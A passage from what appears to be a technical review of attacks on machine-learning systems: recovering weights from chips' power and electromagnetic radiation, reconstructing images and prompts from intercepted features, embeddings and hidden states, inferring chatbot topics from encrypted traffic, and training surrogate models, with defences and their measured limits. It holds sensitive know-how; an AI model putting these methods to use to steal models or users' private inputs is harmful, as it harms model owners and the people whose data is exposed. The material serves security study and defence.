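If a thief can read neither the link nor the memory, the chip's physical behaviour may still reveal something about the weights. A chip tends to draw more power, and to radiate more strongly, when more of its stored bits change. To calculate a layer's output, it repeatedly multiplies an input x by a weight w and adds the product to a running sum z:

zᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ · xᵢ + zᵢ, starting from z₀ = 0

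An attacker who knows the inputs can try possible values for a weight. For each value, they predict how many bits of the running sum would change and compare these predictions with measurements from many runs. The value whose predictions correlate best with the measurements is probably the right one, and the attacker then moves on to the next weight. Cryptographers developed this method, called correlation power analysis, to find secret keys.

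Suppose the running sum is zero and the weight is either 2 or 3. With an input of 3, the new sum is 6 or 9, in binary 0110 or 1001. Two bits change in both cases, so the measurement doesn't reveal which weight was used. With an input of 5, the sum is 10 or 15 (1010 or 1111), so two bits change if the weight is 2 and four if it is 3. The attacker therefore needs varied inputs and, because real measurements are noisy, very many recordings, or traces.

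BarraCUDA, a 2025 attack, used this method to recover some of a network's weights from the electromagnetic radiation of a Jetson Nano. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* (2026) uses the same kind of radiation to recover a language model's prompts and output.

*Kraken* (Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues, 2026) extracts weights considerably more efficiently than BarraCUDA. GPUs run their calculations in groups of 32 threads. BarraCUDA modelled the power consumption of only one thread, while *Kraken* models all the threads in a group that use the same weight. Horvath and colleagues held a probe over the chip of a Jetson Orin Nano running a two-layer network and recovered all 288 weights of its first layer. They report needing 100,000 traces on average (300,000 in one place in the paper), compared with millions for BarraCUDA. When they combined three measurements from each trace, they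 found one of the weights after little more than 10,000 traces.

The target was easier to attack than most real ones. The network was tiny, and its weights were 8-bit integers. Horvath and colleagues also chose the inputs themselves, setting most of them to zero so that each result depended on a single weight.

Horvath and colleagues also tried to pick up radiation from further away. They placed an antenna behind a pane of glass, 100 centimetres from an RTX 4090, a consumer GPU that was running the language model Llama 3.2 1B. They assumed they already knew seven neighbouring weights and tried to identify the eighth from 5,106 possible values. After two million traces, the correct value ranked first in one of the model's matrices, fifth in another and twelfth in a third. This shows that the radiation depends on the weights, but stealing the whole model would require recovering a billion of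 them. They describe the attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical.

They argue that the threat should be taken seriously because many companies fine-tune an open model with a technique called LoRA, which trains a comparatively small set of additional weights. A thief can download the open model and needs to extract only the additional weights.

### Why a whole model is harder

Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (November 2026) argued in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* that earlier results had made this kind of theft look easier than it is. Three of the researchers had also worked on BarraCUDA and *Kraken*. Earlier attacks had recovered only a few weights, mostly from the first layer or two, and often from networks with random weights. Qaiss and colleagues asked what it would take to recover every layer of a trained network.

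They answered this with a simulation in which the attacker knows the architecture and measures the number of changed bits perfectly, without noise. Under these conditions, an attacker can find the key of AES, a standard encryption method, with fewer than ten traces. Neural networks needed far more:

| Network | Layers | Weights | Traces for a copy as accurate as the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 8 | 550,000 | 5,000 |
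| VGG-11 | 11 | 9.7 million | 20,000 |
| ResNet-18 | 21 | 11 million | More than 200,000 |

The attack failed on ResNet-18 even with 200,000 traces and more than $5,000 of computation. Depth seems to matter much more than size, since ResNet-18 has only slightly more weights than VGG-11.

One reason is that a classifier gradually discards the differences between its inputs. It turns many different photographs of cats into the single answer "cat", so the values in its deeper layers vary less from one image to the next. The attacker depends on that variation to tell possible weights apart.

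The other reason is rounding. Networks often calculate with 16-bit floating-point numbers, which are about 0.0078 apart between 8 and 16. If the running sum is 8 and the input is 1, weights of 0.002 and 0.003 both leave the sum at 8 after rounding. No bits change in either case, so even a perfect measurement cannot distinguish the two weights.

Rounding also explains why the copies worked so well. If two weights usually lead to the same rounded sum, it rarely matters which one the copy contains. The copy of the small classifier matched the original's accuracy of 84.45% with 5,000 traces, although Qaiss and colleagues could not recover all the original's weights exactly even with 150,000 traces.

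They then added noise, measured in changed bits. They needed about 200,000 traces to copy the small classifier at a noise level of 4, and about 400,000 at a level of 8. At 16, even 800,000 were not enough. They estimated the noise in BarraCUDA's real measurements at 850. At that level, they simulated 12.24 million traces of EfficientNet-B0, a trained image classifier, and exactly recovered 33.9% of the weights in the first layer and 1.74% in the second.

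The estimate of 850 is indirect. Qaiss and colleagues could not determine the noise level from BarraCUDA's data, so they looked for the level at which their simulation reproduced BarraCUDA's success rate. Their simulated attacker uses one measurement per weight from each trace, while *Kraken* combines several, so a better attack might need fewer traces than the simulated one. Qaiss and colleagues add that networks with integer weights, such as the one in *Kraken*, may be easier targets. Still, the gap between 16 and 850 is so large that I do not expect these improvements to close it.

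### Whether a side channel is an interface

Side channels, such as the radiation of a chip, need different defences from ordinary interfaces, so it is more useful to treat them separately, as Banerjee and colleagues do, than to call every channel that reveals a model an interface. Horvath and colleagues read 288 weights from a chip's radiation. An operator can protect an ordinary interface by asking for a password, encrypting the data or logging who uses it, but none of this works on radiation. The chip must have the weights in usable form when it calculates with them, so it may radiate information about them even if the operator encrypts every link and the whole memory. Horvath and colleagues suggest metal shielding against distant antennas. Against a probe held over the chip, they recommend randomising the calculation or the order of its steps.

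Memory addresses are a borderline case. They travel over a physical bus, which a designer could protect, but hiding them adds a lot of overhead. Hu and colleagues estimate that one method requires up to ten times the memory traffic.

### Exact, approximate and partial copies

The attacks differ greatly in what the thief obtains. The table ranks them from the most complete result to the least.

| Attack | Access | Result | Evidence |
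|---|---|---|---|
| Naskar | Administrator rights on the device | All weights, byte for byte | Real device |
| Zhu and colleagues | Tap on the PCIe link | Architecture and weights, with identical accuracy | Three real GPUs |
| Qaiss and colleagues | Perfect measurement of bit changes | Approximate weights for networks of 8 and 11 layers, with equal accuracy | Simulation |
| Hu and colleagues | Addresses and timing on two buses | Architecture, with errors in about 2 to 13% of layers | Profiling software in place of a tap |
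| Horvath and colleagues, near the chip | Probe over the chip | 288 weights from one layer | Real device |
| Horvath and colleagues, at a distance | Antenna one metre away | Likely values for single weights | Real device |

A probe over the chip requires about as much physical access as a tap on the link and yields far less information. A sensible thief would try the memory and the link first, and would need to measure the chip's radiation only if both were encrypted.

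Partial results can still save a thief work. Qaiss and colleagues kept the layers they had recovered correctly and trained the rest from scratch. The more layers they had recovered, the fewer training images they needed to come within about one percentage point of the original model's accuracy. The architecture is also useful for correlation power analysis, which requires the attacker to know it. A thief could first obtain the architecture from the addresses and then use power analysis to look for the weights.

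Correlation power analysis also requires the attacker to know the network's inputs, which can be harder in a hybrid system if the symbolic component supplies them. In the sudoku app this is simple, since the user takes the photograph. In HyLEAP, only an eavesdropper on the link between planner and network would see the inputs, and they could instead train a surrogate model on the traffic, which is probably much less work than measuring radiation.

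## Input theft: reconstructing private data from intercepted features

A thief who wants a system's inputs can sometimes copy them straight off a link. HyLEAP's pedestrian positions and map pictures, for example, cross their links in plain form, so a recording contains the exact input. Many networks instead pass on features, the numbers that some of their layers calculate from the input. A thief who records features has to reconstruct the original photograph or sentence from them, which takes extra knowledge and often yields only an approximation.

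Researchers have studied reconstruction mostly in split inference. A phone or camera runs the first layers of a network, f, on its input x and sends the features h = f(x) to a server, which runs the remaining layers. This moves most of the computation off the device, and designers often consider it a privacy measure because x never leaves the device. However, an eavesdropper who intercepts h can try to reconstruct x from it. Encrypting the connection would protect h from the eavesdropper but not from the server's operator, who may also try to reconstruct x.

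The experiments below involve no symbolic component. However, the attacks use only h and some knowledge of f, so they work the same way whether a second network or a planner receives the features.

### Searching and decoding

Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Privacy Risks of Split Inference*, set out the two main methods. In a search, the thief starts with a guess for x, calculates its features and keeps changing the guess to make this sum smaller:

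d(f(x), h) + λR(x)

Here d measures how far the guess's features are from the intercepted ones, R penalizes implausible inputs, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. To search efficiently, the thief needs the weights of f to work out which change to x would reduce the sum. A thief who can only run f on chosen inputs can still search by trial and error, with poorer results.

The other method is to train a decoder, a second network that turns features back into inputs. The thief runs f on many public photographs, records each photograph with its features, and trains the decoder on these pairs, without needing f's weights. Training takes time, but the decoder then needs only a single pass for each intercepted message, while the search method has to start over for each one.

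Neither requirement is hard to meet if f runs on a product that anyone can buy. The thief can feed photographs to their own copy of the device and record what it sends, or steal the model first by extracting its weights, as Naskar did from a Jetson module.

Suppose, for example, that a picture has only two pixels, with brightness 7 and 3, and f is a linear layer that outputs their sum and difference. If the eavesdropper records h = (10, 4) and knows f, they can recover the picture exactly. Adding the two numbers gives 14, which is twice the first pixel, so the first pixel is 7 and the second is 10 − 7 = 3.

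Now suppose f outputs only the sum, 10. The pixels could be 7 and 3, 5 and 5, or 9 and 1, and knowing f doesn't help to choose between them. A search would pick the pair with the lowest penalty. A common penalty favours neighbouring pixels of similar brightness, so the search would return 5 and 5, which is plausible but wrong. A decoder trained on pictures whose first pixel is usually brighter by 4 would return 7 and 3. That is correct here, but the decoder would return the same answer if the pixels were 5 and 5.

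Real layers often fall between these cases. If a ReLU layer follows the sum and difference, the pixels 3 and 7 produce (10, 0) instead of (10, −4), because ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The thief learns that the first pixel is no brighter than the second, but not how much they differ.

A reconstruction combines information from the intercepted features with the thief's assumptions about what inputs look like, so even a sharp picture can contain false details.

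### Photographs

Qiu and colleagues used StyleGAN2, a network that generates realistic faces, to steer their search toward plausible images. They looked for generator settings that would produce a face with the intercepted features. They first adjusted the generator's early stages, which control the overall look of the face, and then the later stages, which control fine detail.

Their main target was a ResNet-18 trained to classify faces as attractive or not, using 64-by-64-pixel photographs from the CelebA dataset. They split the model at three depths and scored the reconstructions by structural similarity (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images.

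| Attacker's knowledge | Early split | Middle split | Late split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights of f, generator trained on other people in CelebA | 0.945 | 0.857 | 0.697 |
| Weights of f, generator trained on a different collection | 0.922 | 0.769 | 0.537 |
| No weights, only the ability to run f | 0.591 | 0.534 | 0.393 |

Losing access to the weights weakened the attack more than moving the split from early to late. Larger pictures and a deeper network also made the attack harder. Against a ResNet-152 processing 224-by-224-pixel photographs, with the generator trained on a different dataset, the score was 0.711 at the early split and 0.560 at the late one.

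A decoder can do much better, even without the weights. In *What Your Features Reveal*, Ren, He and colleagues (2025) trained one on only 4,096 ImageNet photographs and their features. It translates the features into the internal format of an image generator, then corrects the result in one step. They tested it on 1,000 other photographs, at four depths of a ResNet-50, and used an image classifier to identify the object in each reconstruction. The classifier was right for 71.3% of the reconstructions at the shallowest depth, 71.0% and 69.8% at the next two, and 36.8% at the deepest. When the decoder was trained on only 128 pairs, the classifier was still right for 27.7% at the deepest.

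The small number of pairs is somewhat misleading, because the correction step builds on Stable Diffusion 2.1, an image generator that already encodes a lot about what photographs look like. Attackers can download the generator for free, so needing it hardly restricts them, but it is unclear how much of the reconstructed detail comes from the generator. Ren and colleagues also had a vision-language model judge whether the original and the reconstruction showed the same main object. At the deepest layer, the model found a match for 18.0% of the pictures after one correction step and 38.3% after ten. Over the same ten steps, the reconstructions' pixels moved slightly further from the originals. The extra steps evidently made the object easier to recognise while adding detail that was absent from the originals.

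The most relevant of their targets for hybrid systems is YOLO11n, an object detector of the kind that could supply a planner with its list of objects. They reconstructed images from features deep inside it, and the classifier labelled 23.6% of the reconstructions correctly. A thief who wants to know which objects are in front of a camera would do better to steal the detector's list, if that list is sent over a link. The features are useful to a thief who wants details the list omits, such as a pedestrian's clothes or the writing on a sign.

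### Attacks during training

Split learning trains a network across the same divide between client and server. The client sends features to the server, and the server sends back gradients, numbers that determine how the client adjusts its layers. The survey *Oops!... They Stole it Again* (Khan and Michalas, 2025) describes how a dishonest server can exploit these gradients.

In a feature-space hijacking attack, the server first trains an encoder and a matching decoder on public data that resemble the client's. It then sends gradients that train the client's layers to imitate the encoder instead of learning the agreed task. Once they do, the server can apply its decoder to the client's features. The server doesn't need to know f, because its gradients shape f during training. But the client's network learns its real task badly, and a client who monitors the training may notice.

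Later attacks are harder to detect. In the pseudo-client attack, the server trains a substitute for the client's layers on data similar to the client's. The server does not need to know the client's architecture, and because it follows the protocol, the client sees nothing unusual.

Gradients can also reveal labels that the client wants to keep private. If the client computes the usual cross-entropy loss for a classifier, it returns the gradient p − y, where p is the list of predicted probabilities and y has a 1 for the true class and 0 elsewhere. For example, if the network predicts (0.7, 0.3) and the second class is correct, the gradient is (0.7, −0.7), and the negative entry marks the true label. If the client keeps further layers private, the gradients reveal the label less directly. But gradients from examples with the same label still tend to be similar, and several attacks in the survey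 group them on that basis.

An eavesdropper on HyLEAP's training link would not need this inference, because the link openly carries the planner's action probabilities, which serve as the labels.

### Text from embeddings

An embedding is a list of numbers that represents the meaning of a passage. Search programs store embeddings in databases and use them to find passages related to a question. Some companies keep only the embeddings because they believe nobody can turn them back into text.

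*How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) tested this on two commercial embedding services with vec2text, a method Morris and colleagues published in 2023. One network makes a first guess at the text. The attacker then embeds the guess, and a second network compares the result with the stolen embedding and revises the text, up to five times. Elaasar and Lopes trained these networks on about 8.8 million short web passages. For OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small, training took roughly 62 hours on five GPUs.

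Elaasar and Lopes recovered 47.4% of short health-related instructions and 24.5% of general instructions from OpenAI's embeddings, counting only exact matches but ignoring capitals. For Mistral's mistral-embed, they recovered 31.6% and 18.5%. All the texts were 60 to 80 characters long. Many health questions begin with the same words, such as "What are the symptoms of", which may have made them easier to guess, and Elaasar and Lopes warn against applying the health figure to clinical notes. Morris and colleagues had recovered 92% of 32-token inputs (a token is a word or part of a word) in their best setting, but with different data and more favourable conditions.

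Attackers no longer need to do so much training. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes ALGEN, which needs only a few leaked embeddings, and Zero2Text, which needs no training and no embeddings leaked in advance. Both still query the victim's embedding model, which is easy if the victim uses a public service and harder if the model is private.

### Text from hidden states

A language model's hidden states are the features its layers compute, with one list of numbers per token. They contain far more information than a single embedding of the whole passage. When a language model is split between two machines, hidden states cross the link between them.

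*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini et al., 2025) gives the strongest result on recovering text from hidden states. It proves that in standard GPT-type language models, two different prompts almost never produce the same hidden state at the last token. For any two prompts, the squared distance between their hidden states is a smooth (real-analytic) function of the model's weights. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of measure zero. The researchers found weights for which the distance is not zero, which rules out the first possibility. Random starting weights fall in the measure-zero set with probability zero, and the researchers showed that ordinary training doesn't move them there.

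The proof means that the text can in principle be recovered, and the paper's algorithm, SIPIT, recovers it one token at a time. This works because the hidden state at each position depends only on the tokens up to that position. The attacker runs the model on candidates for the first token until the hidden state matches the stolen one, then keeps that token and repeats the search for the second, and so on.

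This means the search takes little computation. Mistral-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁴⁵ possible ten-token prompts, but testing one position at a time takes at most 320,000 trials. SIPIT also uses gradients to try likely candidates first, and on average it tested only 0.19% of the vocabulary, or about 61 tokens, per position.

Nikolaou and colleagues recovered every token of 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from GPT-2 Small in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. They also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts they tried on compressed versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The attacker needs the model's weights and the hidden states for every position at one layer. The proof covers an attacker who has only the last hidden state, but nobody has an efficient algorithm for that case.

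An attacker can check whether a recovery worked by feeding the recovered prompt back into the model and comparing the resulting hidden states with the stolen ones. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (Słowikowski and Majewski, 2026), a slower search on GPT-2 recovered 97.5% of ten-token prompts exactly, and the mismatch in hidden states was about ten orders of magnitude larger for wrong prompts than for right ones. Most errors were in common function words, and content words were almost always correct.

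Longer prompts and larger models make exact recovery harder, but approximate recovery may be enough for a thief. Dong, Meng and colleagues (2025), in *Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, reconstructed a 4,112-token medical consultation from the middle layer of an 8-billion-parameter Llama-3 model whose weights they knew, scoring 86.88 out of 100 for matching tokens. Without the weights, they trained a decoder on similar texts and scored 81.6 on prompts of about a thousand tokens.

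Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, studied services in which volunteers each run some of a model's layers on their own GPUs. The attacker is one of the volunteers, so no break-in is necessary. The attack assumes that this volunteer knows the weights of the other participants' layers, which is realistic because such services run open models that every participant can download. With Llama-65B split among four participants, the last one recovered 88.4% of the tokens in airline reviews. When the user had fine-tuned the model and the attacker didn't know the weights added to the other participants' layers, the attacker still recovered 85.4%.

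### Whether features protect privacy

Features do not protect privacy in general. Text can be recovered exactly from the features of language models whose weights are public. Ren and colleagues' results show that images can be reconstructed from the shallow and middle layers of image networks, even when the attacker has no weights. Features offer some protection against a casual eavesdropper who knows nothing about f and sees only numbers, and a photograph's features lose detail in the deeper layers.

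Noorbakhsh, Khalili and Sehatbakhsh (2026), in *Defense Against Prompt Inversion Attacks*, give a reason why text is hard to protect. Let I(h; x) be the mutual information between the features and the prompt, which is the number of bits that one reveals about the other, and let y be the next token. Then

I(h; y) ≤ I(h; x)

The features help predict the next token only through the information they contain about the prompt, so useful features must reveal at least that information. By the same reasoning, a network that answers a yes-or-no question about a face needs to pass on no more than one bit. Qiu and colleagues attacked such a network, and its early features were still enough to reconstruct the face almost perfectly. Ordinary training had not rewarded the network for discarding the rest of the information about the face.

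### Deeper splits and noise

A defender can let the device run more layers before it sends anything. This helped with photographs, where recognisable reconstructions fell from about 70% to 36.8%, but only at the last stage of the ResNet-50. By then the device has done almost all the computation, so there is little reason to use a server. Running more layers barely helped with a language model. Noorbakhsh and colleagues split LLaMA-2-7B, which has 32 layers, after layers 4, 8, 12 and 16, and an attacker recovered 84.7%, 80.7%, 80.2% and 81.1% of the tokens.

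The device can also add random noise to the features. In the two-pixel example, noise might change h from (10, 4) to (10.5, 3.5), and the thief would calculate 7 and 3.5 instead of 7 and 3. The picture is slightly wrong but still useful. Text can be recovered through even more noise because it consists of separate tokens, so the thief can choose the nearest one. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that SIPIT still recovers the exact text if the noise at each position is smaller than half the distance between the two closest candidates. The noise must therefore be large, which also makes the server's results less accurate.

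Noorbakhsh and colleagues measured this conflict on LLaMA-2-7B, split after layer 4. They report the share of tokens recovered and the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts the next token. A perplexity of 17 means that the model's predictions are as uncertain as a choice among 17 equally likely tokens.

| Defence | Medical texts: tokens recovered | Medical texts: perplexity | Legal texts: tokens recovered | Legal texts: perplexity |
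|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 17.3 | 94.7% | 10.0 |
| Weak noise | 68.7% | 21.4 | 89.4% | 12.3 |
| Strong noise | 26.7% | 4,222 | 56.2% | 903 |
| Standard compression (PCA) to 256 numbers | 82.6% | 26.5 | 94.6% | 12.1 |
| Trained bottleneck of 256 numbers | 51.0% | 60.1 | 51.2% | 11.9 |

Strong noise makes the model useless. The last row shows the researchers' own defence, which inserts small modules into the device's layers to compress each token's features to 256 numbers. The modules are trained to preserve the model's predictions while defeating an attacker. Ordinary compression to the same size hardly hindered the attacker, so the training seems to matter more than the size. The modules slowed the system by 5.6 to 8.4%. They reduced prediction quality only slightly on legal texts, but perplexity more than tripled on medical texts, and in both cases the attacker still recovered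 half the tokens.

The half that the attacker misses may be the important one, because the bottleneck protected rare words better than common ones. From one airline review, the attacker learned that the flight was with Air Austral and that the staff were friendly, but recovered the route "RUN-SEY" as "LAX-G and". In Słowikowski and Majewski's attack, which faced no defence, the errors fell on the harmless words instead.

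### Shuffled and missing pieces

Vision transformers cut a picture into patches and calculate one list of features for each. The version examined in *Position Matters* (Leggio, Rossolini and Biondi, 2026) uses 196 patches. With these networks, the device can also send the patches in random order or drop some of them.

Shuffling the patches lowered an ordinary decoder's average SSIM from 0.700 to 0.246, but an attacker can reverse the shuffling. The network adds a position code to every patch at the start, and traces of the code remain through many layers. Leggio and colleagues trained a classifier to read these traces and put the patches back in order. Their reconstructions were then about as good as without shuffling. Their attacker had a lot of data, a quarter of ImageNet's training pictures.

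Dropping patches permanently removes information. A device that drops 40 patches after each of the first four blocks of layers sends only 36 of the 196. Leggio and colleagues selected such settings as a good balance between privacy and accuracy, and they kept the network's accuracy close to its original level. They trained another network to fill the gaps, which worked better on some models than on others. On a model that had learned by filling in missing patches, the reconstructions kept an SSIM above 0.5 at every depth tested.

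They then removed the position codes from the device's layers and retrained those layers to compensate. Combined with shuffling, this kept the SSIM below 0.4 on a standard model, with a small loss of accuracy. Also training the layers to resist the position classifier lowered the SSIM at the fourth block from 0.385 to 0.280, but reduced the model's accuracy from 80.9% to 72.2%.

A defence can fail because its designers tested it against an attacker who did not adapt. Shuffling defeated only decoders that expected the patches in order. Noorbakhsh and colleagues found the same problem with modules that add a correction to the features instead of replacing them. The attacker used in training recovered only about 50% of the tokens, but the protected features still contained the information, and a new attacker trained on them recovered more than 85%.

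### When the message is a short label

A symbolic component often receives something much shorter than a feature vector. If the sudoku app's network passed on only "7" for a cell, the message would contain at most about 3.2 bits (log₂ 9), and many different handwritten sevens would produce it. A decoder could draw a typical seven but could not recover the one the player wrote. The four numbers that HyLEAP's network returns likewise cannot determine the picture it received.

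The nine probabilities that the improved sudoku system sends for each cell reveal a little more than a label would, for example that the digit looked partly like a 1. The difference is much larger with a language model, whose list of next-token probabilities has an entry for every token in the vocabulary. Elaasar and Lopes cite Morris and colleagues (2024), who reconstructed prompts from these probabilities.

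A short label protects the raw input but can still expose the person it describes. Khan and Michalas give the example of a medical system that outputs "cancer detected". An eavesdropper can't reconstruct the scan from those words, but one who can link them to a patient learns the result without it. Labels also reveal more in combination, as when a series of a pedestrian's positions shows their route.

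The defences for features do not transfer well to labels. A server can usually tolerate a small change to a feature vector, but changing "pedestrian" to "no pedestrian" is a large change, and a planner that receives the wrong label may choose a path that leads to a collision.

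## Output theft: from recorded answers to a working copy

A thief may want a system's output for its own sake. A rival can learn from a haulier's delivery plan which customers the haulier serves and when, and a patient can lose a job over a leaked diagnosis. The thief may need only one message and doesn't care how the system produced it.

Other thieves collect many outputs to train a surrogate model. No single output matters much to them, but they also need the input that produced each one. Delivery plans, for example, are of little use for training without the orders they were made to fill.

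A defence against one kind of thief may not stop the other. For example, a cap on requests hinders someone who needs a hundred thousand answers, but it doesn't protect a patient whose single diagnosis leaks.

### Words from a chip's radiation

People often run a language model on their own device to keep their conversations private. In October 2026, *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs* tested whether the device's electromagnetic radiation reveals the conversation. The researchers ran the language model Llama 3.2 1B on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer about the size of a bank card, and held a small magnetic probe against the underside of the board, beneath the processor.

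They concentrated on the last step in choosing a token. By then the model has condensed the conversation into a hidden state h, a list of 2,048 numbers. It multiplies h by a fixed matrix W to get a score for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary:

z = Wh

This takes about 22.5 milliseconds, and the radiation during that time depends on h. The researchers made 120,750 recordings while the model produced one of 50 sensitive words, such as "cancer", "HIV" or "depression". They turned each recording into a spectrogram, a picture of how strong each frequency was over time, and trained an image classifier to name the word. The classifier was right for 97.2% of the held-out recordings. Networks given the raw signal were right for only 5 to 7%, compared with 2% for guessing.

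The classifier needed fairly little data. It reached 66.1% with 100 training recordings per word and 89.0% with 250. A thief could make these recordings in advance on a device of the same type.

Real replies contain words outside any fixed list, so the researchers also trained a network to estimate h. They multiplied the estimate by W, which is public, to rank the whole vocabulary. For the 50 words used in training, the correct token came first 94.3% of the time. Results were much weaker for 25 new words: in the best version, the correct token was among the top 100 for 67% of the recordings, but practically never among the top five. A thief would learn roughly what an unfamiliar word was about, but could not identify it. For example, an earlier version suggested "doctor" and "patient" when the word was "clinic".

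The hidden state also reflects the user's prompt. The researchers trained a text model to reconstruct prompts from hidden states, using about 2.6 million pairs computed in software from the public weights. When they gave it hidden states estimated from radiation, it recovered the sensitive word in 88.7% of 1,024 prompts. But the prompts they report all asked the model to say "hello" and one other word, which is much easier to recover than an unseen question of several sentences.

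The laboratory conditions also helped, because the researchers fixed the processor's clock speed and the device signalled the start of the multiplication. A thief would have to find the start in the recording and cope with a changing clock. The researchers think both are possible but didn't test either. They expect GPUs to be harder targets because GPUs run faster and do many calculations at once. Like Horvath and colleagues, they propose shielding and shuffling the order of calculation as countermeasures. They also propose masking h with random numbers during the multiplication, but they didn't measure how well any of the three works.

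The classifier with a fixed list of answers may suit a hybrid system better than it suits a chatbot, because a component that chooses among three accelerations, or a few dozen types of object, never produces an answer outside the list.

### Topics from encrypted replies

An eavesdropper on the network can learn something about a chatbot's replies without using a probe or breaking the encryption. Chatbots usually stream their replies a few tokens at a time. Encryption hides the words but not the size of each message or the pause before the next one, and both vary with the text.

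McDonald and Bar Or (2025) showed in *Whisper Leak* that the sizes and timing of encrypted replies can reveal what a user is asking about. They sent 28 language models a mix of ordinary questions and questions about one sensitive topic, the legality of money laundering. They then trained classifiers to recognise that topic from the sizes and timing of the replies. For many models the classifier scored above 98%, where 100% means that it ranked every reply about money laundering above every other reply.

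An internet provider or a government would be looking for a rare topic in heavy traffic. McDonald and Bar Or therefore estimated how well the classifier would work with 10,000 ordinary conversations for each one about money laundering. For many models, it could still identify 5 to 20% of the target conversations with no false alarms. The observer would learn only the topic, not what anyone had written, but that may be enough to harm a dissident or a patient.

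In tests, padding each message with a random amount of extra data, sending several tokens together, and inserting dummy messages each made the attack less accurate, but none stopped it completely. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added text of random length to their streamed replies.

Message size would reveal much less about a link like HyLEAP's, where every reply from the network consists of four numbers.

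### Numbers and decisions

A thief who wants a surrogate can use some kinds of output much better than others. Suppose that a planner scores traffic situations with a simple formula instead of a network:

V = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ + b

Here x₁ is the car's speed, x₂ the distance to the nearest pedestrian and x₃ the distance to the goal, in convenient units. The thief doesn't know the three weights or the bias b, but has recorded four states with their values.

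| Speed | Distance to pedestrian | Distance to goal | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 6 |

Only the speed changes between the top two rows. It rises by 1 and the value falls by 3, so w₁ = −3. In the next row the pedestrian is 2 further away and the value is 4 higher, so w₂ = 2. In the last row the goal is 4 further away and the value is 4 lower, so w₃ = −1. The top row then gives −3 + 2 + b = 9, so b = 10. The thief now has the exact formula and can score any state, including states the car has never been in.

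Four pairs are enough because there are four unknowns, but the pairs must be independent. If the last row had been the state (3, 1, 0) with the value 3, it would only have confirmed that w₁ = −3, and the thief would still know nothing about w₃.

Now suppose the thief sees only which of two states the planner preferred. It preferred (1, 1, 0) to (2, 2, 0), which means w₁ + w₂ ≤ 0. It also preferred (2, 3, 0) to (1, 1, 0), which means w₁ + 2w₂ ≥ 0. The thief can infer that w₂ is between 0.5 and 1 times the size of w₁, with the opposite sign. The true ratio is about 0.67. But weights of −300 and 200 would fit as well as −3 and 2. Further decisions can narrow the range for the ratio, but no number of them will reveal b, which cancels out of every comparison, or the overall scale, since doubling all the weights changes no decision.

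A decision can reveal only a limited amount of information. A choice among three accelerations reveals at most 1.6 bits (log₂ 3), while a value stored as a 32-bit number can reveal up to twenty times as much.

A thief who only wants to imitate the planner's decisions doesn't need b or the scale, but they matter if the copy has to work inside another system. In HyLEAP, for instance, the planner compares the network's values with its own, so a copy with the wrong scale would make the planner stop searching too early or too late.

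### Surrogates of deep networks

The argument weakens for deep networks. They have thousands to billions of weights, and the equations are no longer linear. The solution isn't unique either, because swapping two units in a hidden layer, along with their connections, leaves every output unchanged. And if a ReLU unit outputs zero for every recorded input, a thief can't tell from the record what it would do for other inputs. A thief therefore trains a surrogate to match the recorded answers, and can trust it only for inputs similar to the recorded ones.

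The linear argument still applies to a language model's last layer. Since z = Wh, every list of scores from Llama 3.2 1B is a weighted sum of the same 2,048 columns of W. Someone who collected 3,000 such lists would find that at most 2,048 were linearly independent, which would reveal the size of the hidden state. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) used this in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* to recover the last layer of two OpenAI models, ada and babbage, up to a change of coordinates, for under $20. They did not get a working copy, because the models have many other layers. The attack would not have worked with only a record of the chosen tokens.

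The number of examples a useful surrogate needs depends heavily on what the thief starts with. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained an open model with 32 billion weights on reasoning and answers from one of Google's Gemini models. They then tested it on the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition.

| Training examples from Gemini | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
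| 1,000, chosen at random | 11 |
| 1,000, chosen for quality, difficulty and variety | 15 |
| All 59,000 | 16 |

The Gemini model solved 18 of the 30 problems. With so few problems, a difference of one or two could be luck, but the careful choice of examples clearly mattered more than their number. The open model had already learned a lot of mathematics, and the thousand examples mostly taught it to use this knowledge. The resulting model was good at the kind of problem in the examples but was not a general copy of Gemini.

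This shortcut may not exist for the learned component of a hybrid system. Nobody offers a free model that already estimates values under a carmaker's private reward scheme. A thief who recorded a proprietary system like HyLEAP would probably have to train a surrogate from scratch, on pairs that are often nearly identical. It is unclear how good that surrogate would be.

### Asking and overhearing

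A passive listener has to take whatever questions other people ask, while an account holder can choose them.

Suppose a car brakes whenever a pedestrian is closer than some threshold between 0 and 64 metres, and an outsider wants to find this threshold to within a metre. An account holder asks whether the car would brake for a pedestrian at 32 metres. If it would, the threshold is greater than 32, and the next question is about 48. Each answer halves the range, so six questions are enough (2⁶ = 64). A listener who hears the answers for pedestrians at random distances needs about 127 answers on average to narrow the range as far, and many more if most pedestrians are far away.

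Choosing the inputs helps less when the output is a number. In the linear example, any four independent pairs are enough, so the listener only has to wait until they turn up. Choosing helps most with decisions and with rare situations.

Listeners pay nothing per answer and do not appear in the provider's customer records. The questions they record come from real users, so a surrogate trained on them should work best on the requests that real users make. On an inner link such as HyLEAP's, listeners also see values that no customer sees.

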